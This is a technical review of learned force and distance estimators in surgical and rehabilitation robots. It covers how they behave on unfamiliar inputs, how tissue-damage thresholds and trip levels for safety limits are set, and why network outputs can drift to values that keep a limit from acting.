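# Learned sensors in medical robots: behaviour on unfamiliar inputs and use as safety limits

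## Learned sensors in medical robots and what failing safely means

Medical robots move surgical instruments, needles, catheters or a patient's own limbs. In most surgical robots, a surgeon sits at a console and steers the instruments through hand controls, which is called teleoperation. In rehabilitation, a powered frame moves a weakened arm or leg through an exercise. To do either without injury, the robot's software needs continuous updates on physical quantities such as the force at an instrument's tip, the distance from a needle to the retina, or the gap between two robot arms. Some robots carry devices that measure these quantities. Others infer them from signals they already have, using a model trained on examples. Such a model is called a learned sensor or learned estimator.

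Some designs also use the learned sensor's estimate in a safety limit, a rule that slows, stops or constrains the robot when a measured or estimated quantity crosses a set value. Trained models tend to do well on data that resemble their training data but can do badly on other data, and operations regularly produce situations that no training set contained. A safety limit that depends on a learned sensor can therefore fail in those situations.

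### Why robots infer what they could measure

The natural place for a force sensor is the instrument's tip, which goes inside the patient. *Toward Force Estimation in Robot-Assisted Surgery using Deep Learning* (2020) lists three requirements for a sensor there: it has to be biocompatible, sterilisable and affordable. Meeting these requirements takes a lot of work. Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci robots, sells instruments with built-in force sensors. Because hospitals wash and reuse these instruments, the company had to validate cleaning, moist-heat sterilisation, packaging, biocompatibility and electrical safety, according to the regulatory summary for a revised version reproduced in Innolitics' *da Vinci Force Feedback Instruments* (2026).

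Surgical instruments also have little room for a sensor. Yang, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Shaft-integrated Force Sensing with Transformer-based Dynamics Compensation for Telesurgery*, fitted a commercial force sensor into the shaft of a standard da Vinci forceps. They chose a hollow sensor so that the rods that work the jaws could run through it, but it is still 1.6 mm wider than the shaft. Strain gauges and capacitive sensors are cheaper, but they respond to temperature and to electrocautery (cutting or sealing tissue with electric current), and they can be hard to sterilise. Optical fibres reduce these problems but need more expensive readout equipment.

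One could instead measure force at the other end of the instrument, outside the patient. The robot already records the positions and currents of the motors there, and its software can calculate torques from them. But the motors move the tip through thin cables under tension. These cables rub, they have slack when the motion reverses (backlash), and the force they transmit depends on how they moved before (hysteresis). Some forceps also have jaws much longer than the radius of the pulleys that move them, so resisting a push at the tip takes high cable tension. The forces inside the instrument can therefore far exceed the force on the tissue, which is the one the surgeon cares about. The instrument also rubs against the opening through which it enters the body. Mazidi, Roshanfar and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-based Force Sensing and Impedance Matching for Safe Haptic Feedback*, mounted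 force sensors between the robot arm and the instrument, outside the patient, and trained a network to separate the tip force from that friction.

Engineers can write equations for some of these effects, with limited success. A network can instead learn the relation from recordings, often without new hardware inside the patient, so it may be the only practical option for a hospital with older robots. Some systems also combine a sensor with a network. Yang, Boone and colleagues feed their sensor's readings and the robot's joint signals into a network that removes the cable forces, so even a "measured" force may have passed through a trained model.

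### Four kinds of estimator

The network in *Toward Force Estimation in Robot-Assisted Surgery using Deep Learning* estimates the force of a tool on tissue from colour images and the motion and force signals from the robot's joints. The images help because soft tissue visibly deforms under a tool. *Vision-Based Force Estimation for Minimally Invasive Telesurgery* (2024) uses networks trained on human labels and tool positions to determine whether the tool is touching tissue, and local stiffness models to relate movement to force. Joint torques can supplement the result. Yang, Boone and colleagues point out that cameras often deliver 30 frames a second, and at that rate a purely visual estimate updates only about every 33 milliseconds.

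A catheter, a thin flexible tube that a physician threads through a blood vessel or another passage, has little room for a conventional force sensor. *Self-Supervised Mask-Aware Transformers for Fault-Tolerant FBG Force Sensing* (2026) describes a catheter-scale sensor made of optical fibres with Bragg gratings, short stretches of fibre that reflect a narrow band of light, which shifts under strain. A network converts the signals into force along three axes and also outputs a predictive uncertainty, an estimate of how wrong those force values may be.

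Retinal surgery requires measuring distances far smaller than a surgeon can judge by eye. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) measures depth with light, roughly as ultrasound does with sound. *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection for safer robotically guided retinal microsurgery* (Jungo, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2023) studies a robot that holds an injection needle fitted with an OCT probe. About 700 times a second, the probe records a single line of 674 brightness values, reaching 2.49 mm ahead. For each line, a neural network estimates the probability that the retina's inner surface lies at each of the 674 depths, and the software takes the most probable depth as the distance.

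Collisions between the arms of a surgical robot happen outside the patient, where neither sterilisation nor size is the obstacle to sensing. Software can also compute the distance between the arms from their geometry. Ghiasi, Roshanfar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Minimum-Distance Estimation for Collision-Aware Operation of Multi-Arm Laparoscopy Surgical Robots*, did this to label their training data. A simulator generated 75,655 random configurations of two seven-joint arms, and an analytical model calculated the smallest distance between the arms in each. They trained a network to estimate that distance from eight of the joint angles because they wanted a fast answer during operation.

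### Display, control and safety limit

A robot can use the same estimate in different ways. It can display the number to the surgeon, who weighs it against the picture on the screen and past experience. It can use the number for control, as when software holds a needle at a fixed distance from the retina by correcting its position with every new reading. Or it can stop when the number crosses a set limit.

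Force feedback falls between display and control. Hand controls that push back inform the surgeon, but they also move the hands that steer the robot. Mazidi and colleagues write that most teleoperated systems still lack force feedback partly because this loop is hard to keep stable.

Suppose an estimator returns 2 newtons when the true force is 4. On a display, the surgeon may notice that the tissue is stretching more than the number suggests, and ease off. In a controller set to press with 2 newtons, the robot presses with 4, which is bad, though a separate limit may still catch it. Now put the same estimate into a safety limit set at 3 newtons. The robot should have stopped and does not, and unless the designers added some other protection, nothing stands behind the limit. (An error the other way would merely stop the robot too early.)

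A display or controller uses its estimate constantly, mostly in ordinary conditions, so people have many chances to notice errors. A safety limit matters only in rare moments, such as when a tool slips or a patient moves, and training data are likely to contain few of these. An estimator can therefore have a low average error and still be inaccurate when the limit is needed.

In *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, a survey of robots that work in sustained contact with objects or people, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) write that keeping forces safe requires reliable sensing or estimation, controllers that regulate force, and mechanisms that enforce hard limits while the robot runs. If the estimate is wrong, the robot can still cause harm even when the enforcement works perfectly.

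Mazidi and colleagues rank the uses differently. They consider vision-based estimates attractive for training, monitoring and safety alerts, but less so for continuous force feedback. A jittery estimate at 30 updates a second does make poor force feedback, and it might make an acceptable alarm. But an alarm has to be right at the critical moment, which is arguably harder than being smooth. Ghiasi and colleagues choose a milder use, an audio warning that sounds when the estimated distance falls below 0.2 m and leaves the human operator to react. Even then, an operator who has come to trust the alarm will take its silence to mean that the way is clear.

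### What is on the market and what is still research

Da Vinci surgical robots before the da Vinci 5 had no sensors to measure force directly, according to Yang, Acar and colleagues (2025) in *An effectiveness study across baseline and learning-based force estimation methods*. For the da Vinci 5, Intuitive offers optional instruments that measure force at the tip and reproduce it at the surgeon's hand controls. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, cleared an on-screen force gauge for the system in July 2025 (FDA, 2025) and the revised instruments in March 2026 (FDA, 2026). Intuitive has since brought force feedback to Europe, according to Surgical Robotics Technology's *Intuitive Announces da Vinci 5 Innovations in Europe*. Direct measurement does not remove every risk. The US labelling rules out the force-feedback needle driver in hysterectomy and myomectomy (the removal of fibroids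 from the womb) because of a risk of vaginal bleeding.

The research literature is not fully consistent on which surgical robots sense force or relay it to the surgeon. Mazidi and colleagues write that the da Vinci 5 does not yet give the operator continuous force reflection, which appears to conflict with the regulatory summary, where Intuitive describes this function. Yang, Boone and colleagues write that all other commercial systems lack force sensing. Yet Nakao, Tadano and Sonoda (2025), in *Advancements in robotic surgery for vitreoretinal diseases*, report that two Japanese robots, Hinotori and Saroa, provide physical feedback in the forceps, and the Senhance system also offers haptic feedback. Part of the disagreement may be about terminology, since a robot can derive feedback from pressures or currents at its drives without a sensor at the tip. The da Vinci 5 is the clearest commercial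 case of measurement at the tip, but other robots also give the surgeon some sense of force.

The learned estimators are at an earlier stage. Yang, Acar and colleagues work on the da Vinci Research Kit, an open-source research platform. Ghiasi and colleagues used two general-purpose arms in place of surgical ones. The fibre-optic catheter sensor has been tested inside a live pig. A robot's approval does not extend to a learned estimator that researchers later try with similar equipment. In retinal surgery, for example, the PRECEYES robot has had European approval since 2019, and two of Jungo's co-authors work for the company that developed it, but the team ran its distance estimator on recordings from four pig eyes outside the body.

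### Inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those in the model's training data, though how unlike it has to be is less clear. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) observe in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has no generally agreed definition of OOD, and they offer two ways of thinking about it.

One way to describe how new data differ from training data is to compare their distributions. Here *x* is the signal, such as an image, and *y* is the true quantity, such as a force. In a covariate shift, *p(x)* changes but *p(y | x)* stays the same, as can happen when the lighting is dimmer. In a label shift, *p(y)* changes, as when a surgeon habitually pulls harder than the people who recorded the training data. In a concept shift, the underlying process changes. For example, two tissues may look alike on video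 but differ in stiffness, so the same image now corresponds to a different force. Concept shift is difficult for a safety limit to handle because the input may look normal.

The other way is to consider where a particular model is competent. Even if the inputs have not shifted, a model may do badly on rare ones because it had few examples of them. High forces, which the limit exists to catch, may well be rare in a force estimator's training data.

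A learned sensor in a medical robot can receive unfamiliar inputs because of new anatomy, new tools, degraded signals or broken hardware. Mazidi and colleagues mention a force estimator that other researchers trained on images of a pig's kidney; a human liver would be new anatomy for that model. A tool that was absent from the training videos is also unfamiliar, so *Toward Force Estimation in Robot-Assisted Surgery using Deep Learning* includes a test with an unseen instrument. As examples of degraded signals, Jungo and colleagues collected 258 short OCT sequences from their pig-eye recordings, choosing ones where the retina's position was impossible to label. Hardware failed in the live-pig experiment with the catheter sensor, when optical fibres broke.

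Whether an input is out of distribution (OOD) depends as much on the training data as on the event. A snapped fibre is far out of distribution for a network trained only on intact sensors. The catheter network was built to handle missing fibres, so some fractures are nearly in distribution for it.

### Fail-safe, fail-silent, fail-operational

Engineers use different terms for how a system or component behaves after a failure. A system is fail-safe if its failure leads to a state that does not harm the patient. A component is fail-silent if, after failing, it outputs nothing that the rest of the system could mistake for a valid signal. A system is fail-operational if it keeps working after a failure, perhaps less well, long enough to finish the task or hand it over.

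Whether a robot should be fail-safe or fail-operational depends on the patient's situation. An arm outside the body, with brakes that lock when the power goes, is fail-safe as long as holding still is harmless. Holding still may be harmful when a needle is inside the eye. Nakao and colleagues point out that most eye surgery uses local anaesthesia, so the patient can move suddenly, and a needle held rigidly in place can injure the retina when the head moves. A powered leg frame that freezes in mid-step can make its wearer fall. Devices like these have to be fail-operational at least until the patient is stable. A sensor that stops sending output when it fails protects the patient only if the robot treats the missing output as a fault.

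It is easy to make a wired sensor fail safely when its wire breaks. Many industrial sensors send their reading as a current, from 4 milliamperes at the bottom of the range to 20 at the top. A broken wire carries 0, a value that no working sensor produces, so the controller can detect the fault and stop. Emergency-stop circuits use the same principle, since the machine can move only while current flows and a break anywhere in the loop stops it.

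An ordinary trained network has no equivalent of 0 milliamperes. It produces an output for every input of the right size, and it can't return "no answer" unless its designers add a way to do so. Given noise, a blank image or the signal from a snapped fibre, a force estimator still returns a number of newtons, in the same format as a correct reading. The retinal estimator's software picks the depth with the highest score, so it returns a depth even if blood covers the probe. That depth is always between 0 and 2.49 mm, so a check that the distance is within range will pass every time. Jungo and colleagues warn that models often give wrong answers on OOD inputs with high confidence.

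Conventional sensors can also give wrong readings that look plausible. A strain gauge drifts as it warms up, and the sensor in Yang, Boone and colleagues' forceps saturated, or reached the end of its range, when the internal cable forces grew too high. But engineers can list most of the ways a strain gauge goes wrong and test or design against each one, whereas nobody has such a list for a learned sensor. Jungo and colleagues consider the range of disturbances that could occur in surgery too large for any training set to cover.

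## Setting a safety limit on a learned estimate

A safety limit acts when an estimate reaches its trip level. Before setting this level, the designer identifies the harm that the limit should prevent and finds the force or clearance at which that harm begins. The designer then works out which errors would keep the limit from acting and what the robot should do once it trips. A level chosen another way, such as because it rarely interrupted anyone in trials, may have little to do with injury.

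### Naming the harm

"Tissue damage" is too vague to set a limit on, because a grasper can bruise the bowel, tear its outer layer or perforate it, and each takes a different force. The direction of the force matters too. *Measurement of the Physical Properties during Laparoscopic Surgery Performed on Pigs* reports that a surgeon's strong grip on a vein reached 17 N, while a kidney ruptured when the tip of the closed forceps pushed on it with 4.5 N. A single force limit low enough to prevent the rupture would also prevent the grip.

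For robots that press on a patient's skin or limbs, as in rehabilitation, the designer can set the safety limit to prevent pain. Pain begins at lower pressures than even mild injury, so *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of contact limits, treats the pain threshold as a conservative criterion. It also describes limits on the energy the body absorbs, which may be suitable when the shape of the contact or the softness of the tissue is hard to estimate.

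### The forces that damage tissue

Researchers have tested the strength of bowel, which surgeons handle often, in several ways. Rodrigues and Horeman put single stitches into eight kinds of tissue from ten slaughtered pigs and hung weights on the thread, adding 50 g (about 0.5 N) at a time and leaving each load on for a minute. Large bowel first showed visible damage at an average of 158 g (about 1.6 N), and small bowel at 218 g (about 2.1 N). Across the eight tissues, the averages ranged from 1.25 N for fallopian tube to 11.43 N for fascia, a tough sheet of connective tissue.

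An average is a bad choice for the harmful force, because roughly half the samples fail below it. The 95% confidence interval for large bowel, 136 to 180 g, looks narrow, but it describes how well the study pinned down the average and not how much one piece of bowel differs from another. Working back from that interval and the 30 measurements gives a standard deviation of roughly 60 g. Two standard deviations below the average is then about 40 g, or 0.4 N, a quarter of the headline figure. (This is a rough calculation. It treats the 30 measurements as independent, although they came from only ten pigs.)

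The true threshold may be even lower, because Rodrigues and Horeman looked for damage by eye and think it plausible that microscopic damage came earlier. A safety limit is meant to guard against slips and jerks, but they loaded the tissue slowly and caution that a fast jerk on the thread might give different thresholds.

Bowel tolerates more force from a grasper than from a stitch, probably because the jaws spread the load over a larger area. Barrie, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *An in vivo analysis of safe laparoscopic grasping thresholds for colorectal surgery*, grasped the colon of a live, anaesthetised pig at 10 to 70 N for 5, 30 or 60 seconds and then examined its two muscle layers under a microscope. At 50 N and above, both layers had changed, whatever the duration. At 20 N, the longitudinal layer had changed after 30 and 60 seconds, but not after 5. The 30-second result is weaker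 evidence that holding time matters, because the operator overshot the target force and that grasp peaked at 46 N. The 60-second grasp peaked at only 22 N, so holding time probably does matter, but the evidence comes from one pig, one surgeon and one type of grasper.

If duration matters, a limit on force alone is not enough. Barrie and colleagues also calculated the area under each force–time curve and found that nearly all the significant changes occurred above 300 newton-seconds. The exception was a grasp at 10 N for 5 seconds, for which the area was only 56 newton-seconds. A designer could limit this area as well as the force, but the boundary isn't yet sharp.

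Researchers have chosen different force limits for suturing. *Can you feel the force just right?*, a study of force feedback for trainees, set its limit at 2 N, citing earlier work that found forces below this safe for most tissues. It also cites 2.5 to 5 N as possibly more realistic for pig large intestine. *Robotic hepaticojejunostomy training in novices using robotic simulation and dry-lab suturing (ROSIM)* used 4 N as its threshold for tissue damage. Yet Rodrigues and Horeman tested eight tissues and found that the average force at first damage was below 2 N for three of them, including large bowel.

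In the inner ear, the safety limit can depend greatly on which structure the designer wants to protect. To fit a cochlear implant, a surgeon or robot threads a row of electrodes into the cochlea, the spiral organ of hearing. According to *Robotic assistance during cochlear implantation*, as little as 42 millinewtons can damage the cochlea, but the basilar membrane inside it can be injured at 26 to 35 millinewtons and the thinner Reissner's membrane at 4.2. *Impact of Scala Tympani Geometry on Insertion Forces during Implantation* cites 42 to 122 millinewtons for rupturing the whole partition, which includes bone. The highest of these figures is about 29 times the lowest.

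A safety limit can't reliably be set just above the forces surgeons normally apply, because records of those forces don't show whether the tissue was harmed or how much more it would have withstood. *Tool-tissue forces in surgery* (Golahmadi, Khan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 45 studies of such forces. The averages run from 0.04 N in eye surgery to 9.79 N in urology, according to *Surgeons' Perceptions on the Utility of a Conceptual Novel Force Sensor*. *Comparison of learning curves and cross-over effects using articulating laparoscopic instruments* states that validated thresholds for safe force in living tissue are lacking. For now, a designer should probably use the lowest credible figure for the particular tissue, tool and holding time, and treat even that as uncertain.

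### Dangerous errors, safe errors and the safe state

An estimate that is too low is dangerous for a force limit, and one that is too high is dangerous for a distance limit. Errors in the other direction cause false stops, where the robot halts although nothing is wrong.

An estimator that reads too high is often safe, but that depends on what happens when the robot stops or presses less hard. In catheter ablation, a physician burns small areas of the heart's inner wall to correct its rhythm. *Contact forces during hybrid atrial fibrillation ablation* reports lower success rates when the catheter presses with less than 10 g, and perforation of already burned tissue at as little as 38 g. That leaves a window of 28 g, less than 0.3 N, for all errors in both directions. An estimator that reads too high would keep the catheter from perforating the heart but might also keep the treatment from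 working.

The designer therefore has to decide which state is safe before treating errors in either direction as harmless. Holding still may not be safe for a grasper that is pulling on the bowel, because the tissue stays under tension, and the results from Barrie and colleagues suggest that time under load does damage too. Easing off might be better there, provided the tissue doesn't slip out of the jaws. If no state is safe, as with a powered leg frame in mid-step, a false stop is also dangerous, and the designer has to limit both false stops and missed ones.

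### Calculating the trip level

Suppose the estimate has just reached the trip level *T*. If the estimator reads low by at most *e*, the true force at that moment is at most *T + e*. The robot takes a time *t* to stop, during which a tool moving at speed *v* travels up to *vt* further into the tissue. If the tissue has stiffness *k*, meaning that it pushes back with *k* more newtons for each extra millimetre, this movement adds *kvt*. The true force then peaks at no more than *T + e + kvt*. To keep that peak at or below the harmful force *F*, the designer sets

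*T = F − e − kvt*

In words, the trip level is the harmful force, minus the largest under-reading allowed for, minus the force added before the robot stops.

In an illustrative example, not based on any particular tissue, harm begins at 5 N and the designer allows for an under-reading of 0.8 N. The tissue's stiffness is 1 N/mm, the tool moves at 10 mm/s, and the robot takes 0.1 s to stop. In that time the tool moves 1 mm and adds 1 N. The trip level is 5 − 0.8 − 1 = 3.2 N.

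If the robot meets unfamiliar tissue on which the network reads 3 N too low, the estimate reaches the 3.2 N limit when the true force is 6.2 N. (The next section explains why a network might read too low.) The force then peaks at 7.2 N during the usual 0.1 s the robot takes to stop. The robot's log would show a stop at 3.2 N, as designed, but the force on the tissue passed the harmful level before the robot began to react.

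Some terms in the formula are easier to determine than others. Engineers can measure the robot's speed and delay on a bench, as long as the delay runs from the camera exposure until the tool is at rest. They should also include any movement of the patient towards the tool in the speed. Stiffness varies, but a designer can assume the stiffest tissue the tool is likely to touch. The under-reading, *e*, is the hardest to determine, because a test on familiar data gives its value only for such data, and the formula does not limit how large the error can become on other data.

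Unfamiliar tissue can also increase both the estimator's error and the force added before the robot stops. In *Force-Aware Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, Abdelaal, Fang and colleagues (2025) made two silicone tissue samples in the same mould. The samples looked identical, but one was about 2.7 times as stiff as the other (151 against 55 kilopascals when stretched to double its length). If the tissue in the example were stiffer by that ratio, the force added before the robot stops would rise from 1 N to 2.7 N. The true force could then peak at 6.7 N even if the estimator's error stayed within 0.8 N. If the estimator under-read by 3 N instead, the peak would be 8.9 N.

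A fixed allowance can also be too small when the error grows with force. Suppose that on some tissue the network returns half the true force. At 1 N it is wrong by 0.5 N, which is within the allowance, but the 3.2 N limit trips only when the true force reaches 6.4 N. If the network's output levels off at 3 N, the limit never trips. The designer therefore needs to know how much the network under-reads near the harmful force, where training examples may be scarce.

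A published threshold can be too low for the formula to give a positive trip level. If the harmful force is 1.6 N, the average for stitches in large bowel, instead of 5 N, the two allowances (1.8 N together) exceed it. The designer then needs a more accurate estimator, a faster stop or a slower tool. Slowing the tool is often the easiest. At 2 mm/s, the force rises by only 0.2 N before the tool stops, so the trip level in the 5 N example increases to 4.0 N, and the bowel example becomes just about possible at 0.6 N.

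For distance, the signs are reversed. The trip distance is the smallest safe clearance, plus the largest over-reading the limit allows for, plus the distance the tool travels before it stops. Stiffness isn't included, because the tool hasn't touched anything yet.

### A force penalty that the network can switch off

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Surgical Robotic Exposure Task on Deformable Tissues*, built a controller that relies on a learned force estimate in this way. The robot grips the edge of a flap of tissue and pulls it aside to uncover whatever lies underneath. The controller repeatedly adjusts the pull to reduce a score, *L*, that measures how much of the target remains hidden. To protect the tissue, the researchers added a penalty:

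*L\* = L + τ · P*

Here τ sets the weight of the penalty. *P* is zero if the network's estimate of the largest force in the tissue is at or below a safe value, *F*safe. If the estimate is higher, *P* is the square of the excess.

The penalty applies only when the estimated force exceeds *F*safe, whatever the true force is. Suppose *F*safe is 5 N, the true force is 8 N and the network estimates 4 N. The penalty is then zero and, as Liu and colleagues note, the controller's update rule is the same as the rule without a force term. The robot therefore pulls as though it had no force limit, and it would do the same at a true force of 20 N if the estimate were still 4 N.

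The penalty is also less strict than a stop. It is close to zero just above *F*safe and grows with the estimated excess, so the controller can accept some excess force to get a better view. A designer who wants the force to stay below the harmful value would have to set *F*safe somewhat below that value, as with a trip level.

The network could make errors because none of its inputs indicates how stiff the tissue is. It receives only the initial shape of the tissue's edge, the grasping position and the instrument's movement. It must therefore return the same force for two flaps with the same shape and the same pull, even if they differ in stiffness as much as Abdelaal and colleagues' first two samples did. Its training data came entirely from a simulator that modelled tissue as masses joined by springs and supplied relative rather than calibrated forces. So *F*safe, for which the paper gives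 no value in newtons, would need some conversion before it could serve as a limit for a real organ.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on a sponge and on pig liver outside the body. The predicted shape of the tissue's edge was within 1 cm of its actual shape for pulls of up to 10 cm. They also placed a force sensor under the platform and used it to compare grasping positions, but they don't report how closely the network's force estimates matched the sensor's readings. A network that predicts the shape roughly correctly can still estimate the force badly, because a stiff flap and a soft one may follow much the same path when the same gripper moves them.

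The system also uses the force estimate before the pull begins, to rule out grasping positions that would need too much force. This check and the penalty during the pull rely on the same estimate, so if the network underestimates the force on a certain tissue, the system may accept a bad grasping position and then leave the penalty off. The controller's cap on the instrument's speed doesn't depend on the force estimate. The cap can't prevent excessive force, but it gives a person or another safeguard more time to step in.

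### The cost of false stops

A designer could make a larger allowance for under-reading. In the 5 N example, an allowance of 3 N lowers the trip level to 1 N. This would keep the tissue safe even with the bad estimate, but the robot could hardly pull on anything.

Even the original trip level of 3.2 N restricts the robot more than it seems to. If the estimator can also read 0.8 N too high, the robot may stop when the true force is only 2.4 N, less than half the harmful value. Any manoeuvre that needs more than 2.4 N will be unreliable. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect with their force constraint. From some grasping positions the robot could not finish uncovering the target, and in rare cases the exposure failed because the required pull exceeded the permitted force. They attribute these failures to the physical task rather than to the method, which is fair if the limit is set correctly,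 but a limit that is too low will also prevent the robot from completing tasks it could have done safely.

A false stop takes time and may come at a bad moment, such as halfway through a stitch. The surgeon then has to work out what happened, check the tissue and start again, perhaps with the needle still in it. Too little force can also cause harm indirectly. Barrie and colleagues advise surgeons to avoid hard and prolonged grasps but to hold the tissue firmly enough that it doesn't slip from the instrument's jaws.

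People also adapt to a limit. The vibration warning in *Can you feel the force just right?* could not distinguish the left hand from the right, and the study raises the possibility that users would avoid force in general, even where one hand needed it. Others might override the limit, raise its trip level or turn it off, and they would have a strong motive to do so if it tripped ten times in an operation without good reason. It is unclear how often surgeons would do this with a force limit, but the designer should count it as a risk to the patient, not just an inconvenience.

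Some ways of reducing false stops use up part of the safety margin. A common one is to ignore single high readings and stop only after, say, three in a row. With an estimate that updates 30 times a second, waiting for two more readings adds about 0.07 s to the delay. In the example, the force rises by another 0.7 N in that time, so the trip level has to fall from 3.2 to 2.5 N, which may bring back some of the false stops that this rule removed.

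In theory, slowing the robot before stopping it works better than using a single trip level. If the robot slows from 10 to 2 mm/s when the estimate reaches 3.0 N and stops when it reaches 4.0 N, again with a delay of 0.1 s for each response, the true force still peaks at 5 N, provided the under-reading stays within 0.8 N. The surgeon gains 0.8 N of working range, although the robot moves slowly near the top of it. Like the single trip level, this scheme fails if the network's estimate is 3 N too low.

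The limit could also change with the task. Yasar, Evans and Alemzadeh (2019), in *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery*, argue that it is hard to make one fixed limit tight enough to catch failures and loose enough to allow safe movements. They divided a practice task, moving blocks with a surgical robot, into six steps. For each step, they set limits on the instrument's position and jaw angle using the highest and lowest values from correct runs. When they injected faults, there was often enough time after a limit was crossed for someone to correct the problem before it caused a failure. In those cases, a warning might be enough instead of a stop. But the evidence is preliminary, with ten correct runs by five people new to the console, and the researchers did not test how users would respond to a warning. Limits for each step also require software that recognises the current step.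 If the software mistakes delicate work for a step that allows more force, the robot will apply the wrong limit, even when the force estimate is right.

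## What a trained network outputs on unfamiliar inputs

A network's output on unfamiliar inputs is often more predictable than it may seem, but it tends to be a value that keeps a safety limit from acting. The output's apparent unpredictability makes the allowance for under-reading, *e*, hard to set.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied networks that take many numbers as input, such as the pixels of an image. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs often drifted towards a constant. This constant was close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the best guess one could make without seeing the input.

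### The best guess without seeing the input

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. The optimal constant solution is the one fixed output that gives the lowest average loss over the training data. With squared error, it is the value of *c* that minimises

(1/*N*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *c*)²

where the *y*ᵢ are the *N* true values, or labels, in the training data. The slope of this expression with respect to *c* is −(2/*N*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *c*), which is zero when *c* equals the mean of the labels. A force estimator trained with squared error on forces that average 1.2 N therefore has an optimal constant solution of 1.2 N.

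The constant is different for other losses. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing between categories, it is the share of each category in the training data. For a network that learns to output a mean and a variance by fitting a normal distribution, it is the mean and variance of all the training labels.

Kang and colleagues tested these three losses across eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred faces, sketches of objects that the network had learned from photographs, and skin images from patients in other countries. The researchers measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple model to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily this model distinguished the two, the closer the network's outputs generally came to the constant.

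None of the datasets Kang and colleagues used involved force or distance. Only two had continuous labels, and for those the networks output a mean and a variance. The networks trained with squared error predicted rewards in a classification task. It is reasonable to infer that a force estimator trained with squared error would drift towards the mean training force, but Kang and colleagues did not test one.

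Their explanation starts with what each layer of a network does. It multiplies the features from the previous layer by a matrix of weights and adds constants, called biases. In a trained network, the weights respond mostly to a limited set of patterns that recur in the training data. Features from an unfamiliar input match these patterns less well, so the multiplication gives smaller numbers, and the effect builds up from layer to layer. Near the output, little of the input's contribution remains and the biases largely determine the result. (The next section describes a vision network that output only a bias.)

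To check this, Kang and colleagues calculated what the biases alone would produce if the features in a late layer were zero. The result was close to the optimal constant solution. They also offer a partial proof, but only for simplified networks that sort inputs into two classes.

### Exceptions and later evidence

The drift is a tendency, and Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. In one, they altered images of handwritten digits to mislead a classifier. These adversarial inputs were less like the training data than ordinary digits, yet they produced stronger features and outputs further from the constant. In the other, a network estimated people's ages from their faces. Blurring the images moved its output towards the constant, but impulse noise, which scatters specks over an image, moved it away, with noisier images producing older estimates. The researchers suspect that the network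 had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A force network might similarly have learned to treat glare as a sign of stretched tissue, so a wet surface could raise its estimate.

Other research gives the mechanism mixed support. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reported that unfamiliar inputs cluster near a single point in a trained network's feature space. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, call it a common observation that familiar inputs produce features further from zero than unfamiliar ones do. But Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, show that the reverse can happen in some off-the-shelf image classifiers. A designer who builds a force estimator on such a network shouldn't count on the drift.

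Müller and Hein found that black or single-colour images often produce small features. A covered lens would produce roughly this kind of image, so the network's output may be more likely to drift to its default when the lens is covered than when the camera sees an unfamiliar organ.

### A limit that never acts

Suppose the estimator's training forces averaged 1.2 N. If its output drifts all the way to that average, the estimate is about 1.2 N whether the true force is 1 N or 10 N. The limit, set to trip at 3.2 N, then never acts. Nobody is likely to notice, because 1.2 N is an ordinary reading. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, consider a plausible constant more dangerous in some respects than an output that visibly runs away, because it arouses less suspicion.

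Choosing another trip level would hardly help. A limit set below the average force would stop the robot during much of its normal work, so any usable trip level is above the average, and a reading equal to the average never trips it.

Even a partial drift of the estimate toward 1.2 N can be dangerous. Suppose, as a simplification, that the estimate lies a fixed fraction of the way from the true force to 1.2 N. If that fraction is 30%, the estimate reaches 3.2 N when the true force is about 4.1 N. The force then peaks at about 5.1 N before the robot stops, just above the 5 N at which harm begins. If the fraction is 50%, the peak is 6.2 N.

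The mean is also on the unsafe side of a distance limit. Suppose a needle should stop 0.4 mm from the retina and the training distances averaged 1.1 mm. If the estimate stays at 1.1 mm, it never reaches the 0.4 mm limit, even when the needle touches the retina. An estimator that scores a list of possible depths, like the one Jungo and colleagues studied, would default to the distribution of depths in the training data if it was trained with cross-entropy. The software would then pick the most common depth instead of the mean.

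A controller that uses the same estimate makes this worse. If it is meant to hold the needle at 0.6 mm and the estimate stays at 1.1 mm, it will keep advancing the needle. The limit that should prevent this depends on the same stuck estimate.

### How other models extrapolate

Estimators with only a few inputs, such as joint angles or motor torques, can behave quite differently from those with many. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged, so the network's output consists of straight pieces. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that, for two-layer networks under idealised training, the output approaches a straight line as the input moves away from the training data. In their experiments, the output became almost straight as soon as the input left the training range. *Extrapolation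 and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) extends the result to deeper networks.

Whether the straight line is dangerous depends on the true curve. Rocha and colleagues give the example of a network that learns *y* = *x*² from data up to *x* = 3. Beyond that point, its output continues with a slope of about 6, so at *x* = 6 it returns roughly 27 when the true value is 36. Soft tissue usually stiffens as it stretches, so the force also rises faster than a straight line, and such a network would underestimate the force beyond its training data.

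The line can be correct if the true relation is linear, but Xu and colleagues found that the training data must also cover all directions. Their networks extrapolated badly when one input was constant throughout training or when some inputs were always negative. A force estimator trained on recordings of pulling but not pushing has this kind of gap in its training data.

It is not fully clear why image networks drift towards a constant while these networks continue in a straight line. Rocha and colleagues point to layers that normalise the features and to outputs with built-in bounds, but Kang and colleagues saw features shrink in networks without normalisation too. The range of the inputs may matter more. Pixel values have a maximum, so an unfamiliar image has a different pattern but not much larger numbers, whereas a motor torque can go far beyond anything in the training data. The theory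 does not clearly predict how an estimator that combines images with torques will behave.

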